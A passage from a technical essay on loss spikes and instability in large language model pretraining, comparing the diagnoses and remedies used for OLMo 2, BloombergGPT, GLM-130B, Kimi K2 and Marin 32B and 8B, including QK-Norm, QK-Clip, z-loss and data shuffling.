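RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain. Normalizing the output controls how much each block can add to the vector x that passes through the model. The team also added QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. Neither change worked well alone, so testing them one at a time could have led the team to reject both. Together, the two changes reduced both the spikes and the slow growth of the gradient norm, which filtering the text had not done.

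It is less clear whether the type of normalization matters. OLMo-0424 used layer normalization without learned parameters, and AI2 saw no difference when it switched to RMSNorm. But Chen and colleagues found that adding learned gains to RMSNorm largely eliminated fast spikes. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, every model without gains spiked, while every model with them trained smoothly.

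The learning rate may explain the disagreement. OLMo 2's 7B model had a peak learning rate of 0.0003, hundreds of times lower than the rates at which Chen and colleagues provoked spikes, so learned gains may help only when training is already close to failure. The comparisons also differ because AI2 changed the normalization formula as well as adding gains. Testing gains alone in a 7-billion-parameter model at a normal learning rate would be more informative.

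Another anomaly came from the code AI2 used to add z-loss, the penalty on the size of the output scores. Two programs computed the same loss but different gradients, probably because of rounding, and the training curves separated. The difference didn't affect the model's prediction loss or its benchmark scores, but the team still went back to the point where the curves separated and retrained with the original program.

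### Shrinking embeddings and AdamW's ε

Weight decay also made OLMo's embeddings too small. At every step it multiplied each parameter by 1 − 0.1 · α, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.0003, an embedding that received no other updates would shrink to about 5% of its original size over 100,000 steps.

Small embeddings destabilize training because of the layer normalization that follows them. Its output is the same size however small its input is, so a small change in a small embedding has a large effect. Halving the embedding's length doubles the gradient flowing back through the normalization.

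*Spike No More* (2023) sets out the theory behind this. Each layer adds its output to a vector that also bypasses the layer through a "shortcut". The paper derives an upper limit on the gradient and concludes that avoiding spikes requires small parameters inside the layers and a large vector on the shortcut. It recommends scaling up or normalizing the embeddings so that their entries have a standard deviation close to 1. In its experiments, methods that met both conditions avoided spikes. BigScience's embedding normalization meets the second condition, which may be why it helped the 104B model.

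In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) looked for this problem in an OLMo model from July 2024. He passed 500 documents through saved checkpoints and measured the activations in each layer. The activations shrank during training and were smallest in the early layers, where the theory predicts the most trouble. But ten entries in the embedding layer had grown beyond the range of values seen at initialization, and such large outliers can cause rounding errors.

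Merrill suggested that both the shrinking embeddings and the outliers might have destabilized the run. His measurements come from a single run and can't show that either caused spikes, but a test in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* supports his suggestion about the embeddings. Walsh and colleagues tried the remedies from *Spike No More* and found that they affected how fast the model learned, so they switched off weight decay for the embeddings instead. The embeddings then settled at a healthy size, and the spike score fell by more than 40%. Spikes still occurred, so shrinking embeddings were only one of the causes.

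AI2 also lowered ε from 10⁻⁵, the value used in OLMo-0424 and the default in some popular training programs, to 10⁻⁸. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a gradient norm of 0.4, a typical gradient entry is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the old ε. A parameter with a steady gradient of that size would move by only a third of the learning rate at each step with the old ε, and by almost the full rate with the new one. In AI2's comparison, the loss fell faster with the lower ε, and the gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower.

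This fits one part of Molybog's theory, since a smaller ε leaves fewer parameters almost frozen. But Molybog's 546-billion-parameter model already used an ε of 10⁻⁸ and still had severe spikes. If gradients shrink as models grow, lowering ε may only delay the problem until models get larger.

### The combined recipe

OLMo 2 used all the fixes together, and its loss and gradient curves are much smoother than OLMo-0424's. AI2 had also changed the training text, so comparing the two full runs can't show how much the fixes contributed. The separate tests are better evidence, although each covers only one change or pair of changes.

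AI2 tested the new recipe at several learning rates. It trained normally at up to four times the original rate of 0.0003, but at ten times the original rate, the loss spiked several times before warmup finished and did not fully recover.

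## Signals from inside the layers: BloombergGPT, GLM-130B and Kimi K2

A model's overall gradient norm can rise because of any one of hundreds of components, so it gives engineers little idea of what to change. AI2 learned more by measuring OLMo's embeddings separately. Other teams also examined the size of individual weights (BloombergGPT), the gradients of each layer (GLM-130B) and the attention logits (Kimi K2).

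### The elbow in BloombergGPT

BloombergGPT is a 50-billion-parameter model for financial text, which Bloomberg trained on 512 A100 GPUs. *BloombergGPT* (2023) includes a chronicle of the run and the failed attempts before it. In the first attempt, v0, the team trained the model on financial documents in date order from 2007 onwards and validated it on text from 2022, so they expected the validation loss to be much higher than the training loss. After a week both losses had almost stopped falling, and the team couldn't tell whether the date order or some other fault was responsible. They abandoned the date order because waiting would have meant training for a long time "without any diagnostic signal".

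The next attempt, v1.0, used shuffled text and improved much faster. After about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days, the gradient norm began to rise steadily, with occasional spikes. Some of these spikes coincided with jumps in the validation loss. The team believed the rising norm was causing the jumps and tried four fixes:

| Run | Starting point | Changes from v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | Step 10,800 of v1.0 | Peak learning rate cut from 0.0001 to 0.00008 |
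| v1.2 | Step 20,100 of v1.1 | Peak learning rate cut to 0.00006, clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 |
| v1.3 | Step 10,800 of v1.0 | 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer |
| v1.4 | Step 12,000 of v1.3 | The changes from v1.2 and v1.3 combined |

All four also shuffled the remaining text more thoroughly. None worked, although to save time the team sometimes gave up at the first signs of another rise.

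The engineers then plotted the norm of each component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights so that they could compare large and small components. Every component followed a similar, harmless trend except the layer normalization at the input of the first layer. Its learned multipliers, γ, which start at 1, shrank until about step 12,000 and then abruptly started growing, which gave the curve an "elbow". The team also plotted 60 of the 7,680 multipliers individually, and all 60 turned upwards at about the same time, so the elbow did not come from a few extreme values.

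During this search the team found a bug that applied weight decay to γ. Programs normally exempt γ because its neutral value is 1. If v1.0 used the same decay setting as the final run, 0.1, decay alone would have shrunk γ by about 11% in 12,000 steps, which could explain the early fall. But as the team noted, a steady pull towards zero doesn't explain why γ suddenly started growing.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traces another kind of rise in the gradient norm to an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the learning-rate schedule. This makes a link between Bloomberg's bug and its gradients more plausible. But Defazio explains a rise late in training, and the rise in v1.0 began before the model had read a tenth of its data.

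### Eleven changes at once

Bloomberg abandoned v1.0 and started again from scratch with 11 changes. Four of them had already failed in the middle of a run: a lower learning rate, a lower clipping threshold, 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer and fuller shuffling. The others were:

- no weight decay on γ;
- a layer normalization after the embedding, which BLOOM had and Bloomberg had earlier removed;
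- a longer warmup, of 1,800 steps;
- half-sized batches for the first 7,200 steps;
- a new random seed;
- smaller starting weights in some matrices;
- an extra scaling step in attention, meant to improve numerical stability.

The new run, v2.0, trained smoothly for 42 days. The team says it can't conclude which change was decisive. The failed fixes rule out little, because they all started from step 10,800 or later, when the cause of the elbow may already have been in place. A lower learning rate from the first step, for example, might still have prevented it. The anomaly looks structural because it came back after several retries, but the team never isolated its cause. Rerunning v1.0 from scratch with only the weight decay bug fixed would have shown whether the bug was necessary for the elbow, and the run would have reached that point in about five days.

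The team began monitoring the norms of γ in the first layer and in the restored embedding normalization. Both stayed smooth over the 42 days.

The validation loss then stopped improving, and the team began to doubt whether it was a good guide. All the validation text came from July 2022, so the engineers made a second validation set from training text that the model had not yet read. They compared the two using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

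| Step of v2.0 | Perplexity, July 2022 text | Perplexity, second set | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115,500 | 8.30 | 8.43 | 38.79% |
| 126,600 | 8.34 | 8.40 | 37.86% |
| 133,200 | 8.35 | 8.38 | 37.02% |

The model was still getting better at predicting text like its training data, while its results on newer text and on MMLU got slightly worse. With only the original validation set, the team would have thought learning had stopped. They went back to step 115,500 and lowered the learning rate, and later added dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero during training. Each attempt helped briefly before the validation loss flattened again. The team ended the run with about a fifth of the data unused.

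### Embedding gradients in GLM-130B

GLM-130B is a 130-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained on 400 billion tokens between May and July 2022. They used FP16 so that the model would run on older GPUs that lack BF16. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 30 failed trials at the 100-billion-parameter scale. Tsinghua University's web page for the project, also titled *GLM-130B*, lists many obstacles, including large gradient norms in the input embeddings, the placement of layer normalization, the precision of the attention calculation, and "numerous mistakes we ourselves made".

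One successful change was DeepNorm, a form of layer normalization that computes

LayerNorm(√(2N) · x + f(x))

where x is the vector entering a block, f(x) is the block's output and N is the number of layers. With GLM-130B's 70 layers, it multiplies x by about 11.8. DeepNorm also divides the starting weights of several matrices by the same factor. *Spike No More* later recommended a similar combination.

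Zeng and colleagues found that the gradient norm usually spiked a few steps before training collapsed. When they measured it layer by layer, the embedding layer stood out. Early in training its gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and it fluctuated wildly. Researchers working on image models had dealt with a similar problem by freezing the first layer, but a language model has to learn its embeddings. GLM-130B's engineers shrank the embedding gradient with one line of code:

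word_embedding = word_embedding · α + detach(word_embedding) · (1 − α)

The detach function returns the same values but makes the program treat them as constants when it computes gradients. If e is the embedding, the new value is αe + (1 − α)e = e, so the model's predictions don't change. The derivative is α + 0 = α, so only a fraction α of the gradient reaches the embedding table. The team used α = 0.1. BLOOM's embedding normalization, by contrast, changed the model's predictions and hurt its zero-shot performance.

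Gradient clipping may explain why shrinking the embedding gradient helped GLM-130B, even though its optimizer, AdamW, takes nearly the same steps when all of a parameter's gradients are divided by 10. Suppose the embedding's gradient norm is 30, the norm for the rest of the model is 1, and the clipping threshold is GLM-130B's 1.0. Clipping then divides every layer's gradient by about 30. Multiplying the embedding gradient by α = 0.1 reduces its norm to 3, so clipping divides by only about 3.2. AdamW would cancel a constant division, but this one changes whenever the embedding gradient fluctuates, so a spike in the embedding gradient disturbs the updates of every layer. Shrinking that gradient makes these disturbances smaller. It may also have prevented some FP16 overflows, since the embedding layer had the largest gradients.

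Zeng and colleagues compared training with and without embedding gradient shrinkage and reported that α = 0.1 removed most spikes. The reduction in loss spikes and collapses is better evidence that shrinkage stabilized training than the lower gradient norm, because multiplying the largest part of the norm by 0.1 lowers the total even if training is no more stable. The final run still had three late divergences, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped with them. The embedding gradient therefore seems to have contributed to the instability, whatever made it so large.

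BigScience, AI2 and Bloomberg also mention the embedding or the layer next to it in their records. This part of the model may be especially fragile, but later teams also knew to look there. Bloomberg restored the embedding normalization partly because the faulty γ was so close to it.

GLM-130B's other problem was that its attention scores became too large for FP16 as the model grew. The engineers tried an existing remedy that subtracts the largest score during the calculation, but training still failed to converge. BF16 has enough range for such scores, but it doesn't stop them from growing.

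### How attention logits grow

Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel. A head multiplies the vector x for each token by two weight matrices to get a query q and a key k. It then computes a logit z for each pair of tokens and converts the logits into weights a that add up to 1:

```
q_i  = x_i · W_q
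k_j  = x_j · W_k
z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
a_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im)
```

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector, then

|z_ij| ≤ ‖x_i‖ · ‖x_j‖ · ‖W_q‖ · ‖W_k‖ / √d

Normalization usually keeps x at a moderate size, so very large logits require large weight matrices. Because the logit scales with both matrices, doubling each one quadruples it.

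Suppose an attention head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, so their weights are 73% and 27%. If the query and key matrices both double, the logits become 8 and 4, and the weights become about 98% and 2%. If both matrices instead grow tenfold, the logits become 200 and 100, and the larger weight is about 10⁴³ times the smaller. Such weights are called one-hot because one token gets practically all the attention.

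One-hot attention is hard to correct. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is 0.20 at a weight of 73% but almost zero at a weight near 0 or 1. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets almost no gradient to shift it. But if two logits near 1,000 are almost tied, a 1% change in one changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 22,000, and the head can jump from one token to the other. Rounding can have a similar effect, since neighbouring BF16 values just below 1,000 are 4 apart.

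Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced this problem in small models by training them at high learning rates (*Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, 2024). They found the logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because the vectors pointed in more similar directions.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, encountered the problem while preparing to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token, whose largest logits quickly passed 1,000. In an earlier Moonshot model with 16 billion parameters, the largest logits had peaked at about 120 and then fallen without intervention.

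The Kimi team suspects that the Muon optimizer makes logits more likely to explode. AdamW's updates typically change a weight matrix strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon adjusts each update so that it is equally strong in every direction. The team hypothesizes that this makes Muon's updates more likely to reinforce a direction in which the matrix is already large. In its experiments, logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. But Muon can't be the only cause. Jianlin Su, who devised the team's remedy, writes in kexue.fm's *QK-Clip* that the team also found exploding logits in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam.

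### QK-Norm and QK-Clip

The usual remedy is QK-Norm, which normalizes each query and key before the head multiplies them. In the version with RMSNorm, and with the learned gains at 1, every query and key has a length of exactly √d. The largest possible logit is then

(√d · √d) / √d = √d

or about 11.3 for d = 128. However large W_q and W_k become, the logits can't exceed this limit unless the gains grow.

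Wortsman and colleagues give good evidence that QK-Norm works. They trained models of different sizes at different learning rates, with and without a similar normalization. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without it, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, about 1,000 times the typical rate for a large model. Their experiments concerned slow divergence, so they are weaker evidence about sudden spikes. OLMo 2 used QK-Norm from the start, and Marin later added it to a 32-billion-parameter model partway through training.

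Kimi K2 could not use QK-Norm because it uses multi-head latent attention. To save memory when generating text, the model stores one compressed vector per token and never reconstructs each head's full keys, so QK-Norm cannot calculate their length.

Su writes that several other remedies also failed, including lower learning rates and stronger weight decay for W_q and W_k. A soft cap, which replaces z with τ · tanh(z/τ), kept the capped logits below τ, but the logits before the cap continued to grow. Normalizing only the reconstructed parts of the queries and keys limited the logits, but the model then did very badly on long texts. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2*, says only that the team found query-key normalization "inadequate", which could suggest that full normalization had failed in a test.

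Su's solution, QK-Clip, uses the largest logit as a signal to shrink the weights:

1. During the forward pass, record each head's largest logit, S, over all pairs of tokens in the batch.
2. Let Muon update the weights as usual.
3. If a head's S is above the threshold τ, compute γ = τ / S. (This γ has nothing to do with BloombergGPT's.)
4. Multiply that head's W_q and W_k by √γ each. Their product, and so the logit, shrinks by a factor of γ.
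5. Leave all other heads alone.

Kimi K2 used τ = 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25 and the program halves both matrices, which brings the logit down to 100. All the heads in a layer share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. Shrinking that part would affect every head, so the program leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

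In the first version of QK-Clip, the team recorded only one maximum per layer and shrank all the heads in that layer together. When they recorded each head separately, they found that only a few had exploding logits. They had been shrinking the others unnecessarily, and repeated shrinking can push weights towards zero. A factor of 0.99 applied 500 times leaves less than 1% of the original value. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a later model that also used Muon, describes preliminary tests in which clipping shrank a shared key matrix faster than training could restore it, until its weights collapsed towards zero.

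QK-Norm changes the attention calculation for every token, during training and in the finished model, and does not require monitoring the logits. QK-Clip changes the weights only when a logit exceeds the threshold, and it does not alter the finished model's architecture. Because QK-Clip relies on the recorded maximum logit, that logit is a watched signal even if no engineer looks at it.

### Kimi K2's logits during training

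Kimi K2 trained for about 220,000 steps. According to Su's account on kexue.fm, logits in the first heads passed QK-Clip's threshold of 100 at around step 7,000. For tens of thousands of steps afterwards, Muon kept raising the logits and QK-Clip lowered them again. Bai and colleagues report that 12.7% of heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, which is about 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (61 layers of 64). After that, every head stayed below 100, so QK-Clip was inactive for the remaining two-thirds of the run. Su attributes the later fall in logits to weight decay, but reports no test of this.

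The logit curve stayed at 100 while QK-Clip was active, which shows that the clip controlled the logits. The evidence that it prevented loss spikes is weaker. Kimi K2 reportedly had none, but the team didn't train a second copy without QK-Clip, and the 53-billion-parameter test model differed in size. In the one direct comparison, two 3-billion-parameter models, one trained with QK-Clip at a threshold of 30 and one without it, had nearly identical losses. This suggests that the clip does little harm, but it can't show that the clip prevents instability, because the unclipped model was stable too.

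### Standard and added signals

| | BloombergGPT | GLM-130B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals before the closer look | Training loss, validation loss, whole-model gradient norm | Loss, whole-model gradient norm | Loss, largest logit in each layer |
| Signals added after trouble | Weight norms by component, second validation set | Gradient norm by layer | Largest logit in each head |
| Response | 11 changes and a new start | Smaller embedding gradient | Smaller query and key weights in the affected heads |
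| Evidence about the cause | Weak: the team located the symptom but changed too much to identify its cause | Moderate: changing one thing removed most spikes | Strong for the growth of logits, weaker for its link to spikes |

GLM-130B's evidence is better than BloombergGPT's because its engineers acted on the same quantity that had looked abnormal. Experiments by Wortsman and colleagues provide some of the comparison missing for Kimi K2, though they used AdamW and much smaller models.

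Operators can calculate some of these signals later. Checkpoints contain the weights, so Bloomberg could have used saved ones to calculate the norms for v1.0's earlier steps. Gradients and logits also depend on the text in each batch, so a team has to rerun the relevant steps from a checkpoint with the same data to recover them. A spike may not recur in the rerun.

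## Marin 32B: a failed series of fixes and a change of architecture

In 2025, after half a dozen other fixes had failed, Marin's engineers added QK-Norm to a 32-billion-parameter model in the middle of its run. They published no measurements of attention logits, whereas Moonshot AI chose its remedy after measuring them.

Marin 32B trained for 192,000 steps on about 6.4 trillion tokens. The engineers began with a Llama 3-style design and copied the main dimensions of AI2's OLMo 2 32B, but left out the QK-Norm that OLMo 2 uses. For most of the run, each batch held 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. The peak learning rate was 0.0007, more than four times that of K2-Horizon's 32B model. Hall admits that the team had not tuned its settings.

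Marin documented the problems with its 32B run in two places. Its retrospective gives the phases by step count. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* is a page of charts and comments that Marin created on June 25, 2025, soon after the switch to QK-Norm.

### Frequent spikes with quick recoveries

For about 70,000 steps the loss spiked often, much more than in Marin's 8-billion-parameter model or its 70-billion-parameter trials. When Percy Liang posted the loss curve around May 2025, some people thought the run was doomed, others hedged, and several people the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

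The team had two reasons to continue training. The loss recovered from each spike within a few steps, and it was well below the 8B model's loss for the same compute. The comparison with the 8B model was a weak reason, as Marin partly acknowledged at the time, because the two models were trained on different text and some text is easier to predict.

The quick recoveries were better evidence, but only about the spikes that had already happened. Each spike looked transient because it passed and left no visible effect. The spikes kept recurring, however, which suggests a structural fault that an operator could miss by judging each spike separately.

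### Six fixes that failed

| Step | Change | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Gradient clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Loss spikes tended to follow large gradient norms | Spikes continued |
| 72,233 | Clipping of unusually large updates | Update norms jumped before the loss did | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Not stated | Automatic skipping of outlier steps | Advice from Luca Soldaini, a co-author of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | Spikes continued |
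| About 80,000 | Skipping the step that caused a bad spike | The loss had not returned to its earlier level | No lasting benefit |
| 80,000 | Rebuilt optimizer state | Clipping no longer contained the spikes | Steadier gradients for a while, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | Muon in place of AdamW | Same | A spike slightly later, then a rising loss |

The original clipping threshold had done little because typical gradient norms were around 0.2, and clipping began only at five times that. If oversized gradients had been the main cause, the spikes should have become much rarer at the new threshold. But gradient clipping doesn't prevent the large updates that AdamW can make when its running averages lag behind the gradients.

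The next fix therefore acted on the update itself. The program calculated the mean and standard deviation of the last 128 update norms and scaled down any update more than two standard deviations above the mean. One weakness of this rule is that the limit depends on recent history. Suppose 127 of the last 128 updates had a norm of 1 and the other had a norm of 10. If the program stored that outlier at its full size, the limit would be

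1.07 + 2 × 0.79 = 2.65

so an update more than twice the normal size could pass until the outlier left the window. If updates grew slowly, the limit would rise with them.

The team also tested this fix poorly, because they accidentally turned it off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000. It had therefore run for fewer than 2,000 steps when the instability got worse, and Marin concedes that the lapse may have contributed. The model trained on about 200 billion tokens during the lapse, and all the later rescue attempts started from the step-80,000 checkpoint. The lapse might explain why the model stopped recovering from spikes, though not why the earlier spikes occurred.

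Marin's accounts differ on which signal triggered automatic step skipping. The retrospective lists the update norm, with the same limit of two standard deviations that was used for clipping. The June page and Marin's documentation for its training settings list the loss and the gradient instead. The second version is more plausible, because if skipping and clipping had both used the update norm and the same limit, the program would have skipped every update it was supposed to clip.

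The Google Open Source Blog simplifies this history by dating the persistent spikes to around step 70,000 and presenting all the fixes as responses to them. The team changed the clipping threshold at step 56,400, which shows that it was already worried by then.

### The spike that did not recover

By about step 80,000 the team had seen a spike of the kind Bekman calls "not fully recovering", after which the loss didn't return to its previous level. Marin described the spike as tiny in absolute terms and had no explanation for it. An alert based on spike height would have missed it, but the team changed its mind about the run because the loss didn't fully recover.

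More spikes followed, and clipping could not control them. The engineers first tried a fix they called "necromancy". They rebuilt the optimizer's state offline and added a history of update norms from the last good checkpoint, so that update clipping would have valid statistics from the start. The gradients were stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team concluded that the problem was in the model itself.

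It is unclear how long that calm lasted. The retrospective's text gives a few thousand steps, but its table lists a combined total of about 2,000 steps and 20 billion tokens for all the diagnostic restarts. At Marin's batch size, 20 billion tokens is only about 600 steps.

The Muon test is weak evidence about whether AdamW was at fault, because the engineers used an untuned learning rate of 0.002 and kept the schedule they had designed for AdamW. The run looked good at first, partly because some parameters were still warming up. The loss then spiked, and after more training it kept climbing. Moonshot AI's experiments suggest that if growing attention logits were Marin's problem, switching to Muon could even have made it worse.

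Marin does not list a lower learning rate among the fixes. This is surprising, because lowering the rate was the most reliable remedy for OPT-175B and Marin's rate was high for a 32B model.

### Adding QK-Norm at step 80,000

The team finally switched to the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which differed from Marin's existing design only in using QK-Norm. They kept the weights and optimizer state from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. They would have abandoned the attempt if training had diverged.

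The loss jumped at first, as expected when every attention score in a trained model suddenly changes. It recovered in about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps) according to Marin's retrospective, or 6.5 billion (about 200 steps) according to the June page.

By either count, the loss had recovered before the new warmup was a third complete. The speed of the recovery is not very informative, because a lower learning rate usually reduces the loss for a while. Marin also noticed this effect, reporting that the loss dropped too far during the warmup, then rose and settled slightly below its old level. That final level is better evidence that the model had recovered.

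The strongest evidence is that the model trained on another 2.68 trillion tokens, from step 80,000 to step 160,000, without a loss spike. The first 80,000 steps had covered almost the same number of tokens, with spikes throughout. The training loss jumped again near step 190,000, during a first attempt at the final phase, but the team traced that jump to how it shuffled the data.

### Was missing QK-Norm the fault?

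The instability mostly meets the test for a structural anomaly, because it persisted through retries and stopped after a deliberate change to the model. It is unclear whether QK-Norm alone stopped it, since the engineers also repeated the warmup.

The warmup probably doesn't explain the 80,000 clean steps, because it lasted for only 1,000 of them and the learning rate was high again afterward. It might have moved the model out of a dangerous state, as deeper rollbacks did for K2-Horizon, but K2-Horizon spiked again within 1,000 steps. Marin could have tested this by restarting from step 80,000 with the new warmup but without QK-Norm. Running 5,000 steps would have taken less than 3% of the computing time for the full run.

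The earlier fixes may also have contributed to QK-Norm's success. Marin doesn't report turning off the tighter gradient clipping, update clipping or step skipping after switching to QK-Norm. These measures hadn't stopped the spikes on their own, but nobody tested whether QK-Norm would have worked as well without them. In AI2's OLMo experiments, QK-Norm worked well only in combination with another change.

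Leaving out QK-Norm doesn't always cause trouble. Marin's trials with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters ran smoothly without it. So did its 8B run, which made the team confident enough to leave it out of the 32B model. Marin also notes that Meta's Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, and suggests that the right settings might make it unnecessary.

A high learning rate could reconcile these cases. Wortsman and colleagues linked divergence to model size and learning rate, so a 32B model without QK-Norm might be stable at 0.0003 but not at 0.0007. The fault would then be the combination of architecture and learning rate, and changing either could have fixed it. The smooth 70B trials would fit this explanation if they used lower learning rates, but those rates aren't in the retrospective. The trials may also have been too short for the problem to develop.

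The Marin team's diagnosis goes further than its evidence. The team concluded from the failed restarts and the Muon run that the instability was rooted in attention. Those failures made the optimizer's state a less likely cause, but they did not point to any particular part of the model. The evidence for attention is that QK-Norm worked, and it could have worked without removing the original cause.

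Attention logits would be more direct evidence. Someone with checkpoints saved before the switch could run the same text through each and record the largest logit in every head. If some logits had climbed into the hundreds by step 80,000, that would support Marin's explanation. If all had stayed small, QK-Norm must have helped in another way.

Developers have adopted QK-Norm without that kind of proof. In a July 2025 blog post, Mukherjee found it in the latest Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Hunyuan models, and found a related normalization of compressed vectors in DeepSeek-V3. A recent 4.5-billion-parameter model from Arcee did not use it. He still advised using QK-Norm, because it adds little overhead and a team can't be sure in advance that it won't be needed. His most striking example of the risk of leaving it out was Marin 32B.

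Marin kept QK-Norm in its 535-billion-parameter model, with one change. Dial writes that the model multiplies the normalized values by a fixed 1.3 instead of a learned number, so training can't raise the limit on the logits.

### The late loss rise in Marin 8B

The earlier 8B run had a different problem, and Marin found much clearer evidence of its cause. The run had very few spikes, at learning rates of up to 0.0017. The problem appeared in March 2025 in a side experiment. The team had just lowered the main run's learning rate to 0.00017, and in the experiment they lowered it further, towards 0.000017, hoping to make the model easier to fine-tune.

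According to *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, the loss fell for most of the experiment, then began to rise slowly when the learning rate reached about 0.000022. There was no sudden spike to trigger an alert. When the team lowered the learning rate further, the rise got worse, and the validation loss rose too.

The engineers tested three explanations:

- Weight decay might be overpowering the gradients, which shrink late in training. They turned it off, with no effect.
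- The optimizer's state might be faulty. Marin's retrospective on the 8B run reports that resetting it didn't help either.
- The learning rate might simply be too low. They repeated the experiment with a minimum of 0.00003, just above the point where the trouble had seemed to start. In *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, they report that the loss rose at about the same point as before, or even a little earlier.

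Each of these tests changed one suspected cause, except that the team also added some fine-tuning data in the third. The tests narrowed the search, but the training loss couldn't show where to look next. Because the fault came back reliably, the team could repeat the third experiment with detailed logging of gradients and norms, which showed that the output layer's gradient had exploded. In *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the team notes that this happened "quite some time" before the loss rose, so an operator watching that gradient would have had a long warning.

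The remedy was z-loss, the penalty on the output layer's scores. If xᵢ is the score for token i, the model's probability for that token is exp(xᵢ) / Z, where

Z = Σ exp(xᵢ)

The ordinary loss is therefore ln Z − x, where x is the score of the correct token. Adding 50 to every score raises both terms by 50 and leaves the loss unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting together. Z-loss adds the term

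α · (ln Z)²

which is smallest when Z = 1. Marin used α = 0.0001. At that setting, the penalty is only 0.01 when ln Z is 10, but it reaches 1 when ln Z is 100.

The failed run and the successful one differed only in z-loss, so comparing them gives better evidence about cause than the switch to QK-Norm in the 32B run. The main 8B run later gave further but weaker support. With z-loss on, the team lowered the learning rate from 0.0017 to 0.000017 and the loss was still falling at the end, but by then the team had also changed the data and the batch size.

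Marin then tested whether z-loss was safe to use in every run. *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* compares models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 42 billion tokens with and without z-loss. Z-loss had no visible effect on the loss or the benchmark scores under either of the two learning-rate schedules the team tried. The test can't show that z-loss prevents instability, because the models without it were stable too.

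In the test, the output layer's weights unexpectedly grew considerably larger with z-loss, although the penalty should discourage large scores. The scores also depend on the normalization just before the output layer, which multiplies its result by learned gains, and those gains shrank. Z-loss limits the combined effect of the weights and gains, so one can grow while the other shrinks. An operator who watched only the size of the output layer's weights could therefore mistake a healthy run for a failing one.

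While preparing its 535B model, Marin found that the opposite mistake is also possible. The optimizer held the norm of the output layer's weights fixed, so monitoring that norm could not have revealed a problem. Dial reports that without z-loss, the loss still blew up in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. The gains in the preceding normalization had kept growing, and the output scores had grown with them.

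*Tootsie 32B* records that Marin 32B used z-loss from the beginning, but the run still had its long series of spikes. The penalty applies only to the model's output logits, so it does not directly limit the logits inside attention.

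## Faults that the average training loss hid

After the switch to QK-Norm, Marin 32B trained without spikes until the cooldown, the final phase, in which the team lowered the learning rate and mixed in more high-quality text. The first cooldown, from step 160,000 to step 192,000, had two faults. The training loss was misleading about one and did not show the other.

### Marin's shuffle

Near step 190,000 the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, but the validation loss didn't change. On the training curve alone, the jump looked like a spike from which the model had not recovered.

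The training loss comes from new text at every step, while the validation loss comes from the same held-out text each time, so both should have risen if the model had got worse. Marin normally saw the training loss shift alone when the team changed the data mixture, but nobody had changed the mixture this time. The jump strengthened the engineers' existing suspicion of their shuffling method.

Their program did not store a shuffled list of the data. It calculated where to find each block of text with the formula

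p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

Here N is the number of blocks in a dataset, x is a position in the reading order, p(x) is the block to read, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If a and N have no common factor, the program reads every block exactly once. The method takes little compute and doesn't require a stored table.

Its weakness is that each block lies a fixed distance, a, from the previous one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 blocks stored by topic, with 100 blocks on each of ten topics. With b = 0, the first ten blocks are:

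| a | Blocks read | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 | 1 |
| 501 | 0, 501, 2, 503, 4, 505, 6, 507, 8, 509 | 2 |
| 387 | 0, 387, 774, 161, 548, 935, 322, 709, 96, 483 | 7 |

With a = 3, the first 34 blocks all come from the first topic. The program goes through the dataset topic by topic, and the training loss shifts whenever the text gets harder or easier. With a = 997, it goes through the topics in reverse order. Marin warns about very small and very large steps, but a step near the middle, such as 501, can also be poor.

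Marin's program drew a fixed share of every batch from each dataset. This had protected earlier runs from poor shuffling, but it could not help when one dataset supplied a long stretch of similar text.

The team replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a method from cryptography. Mitchell, Stokes and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth-Optimal Random Shuffling for GPUs*, explain how it can shuffle data. The program writes x in binary, splits the digits into a left half L and a right half R, and repeats this step several times:

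```
new L = R
new R = L ⊕ F(R, k)
```

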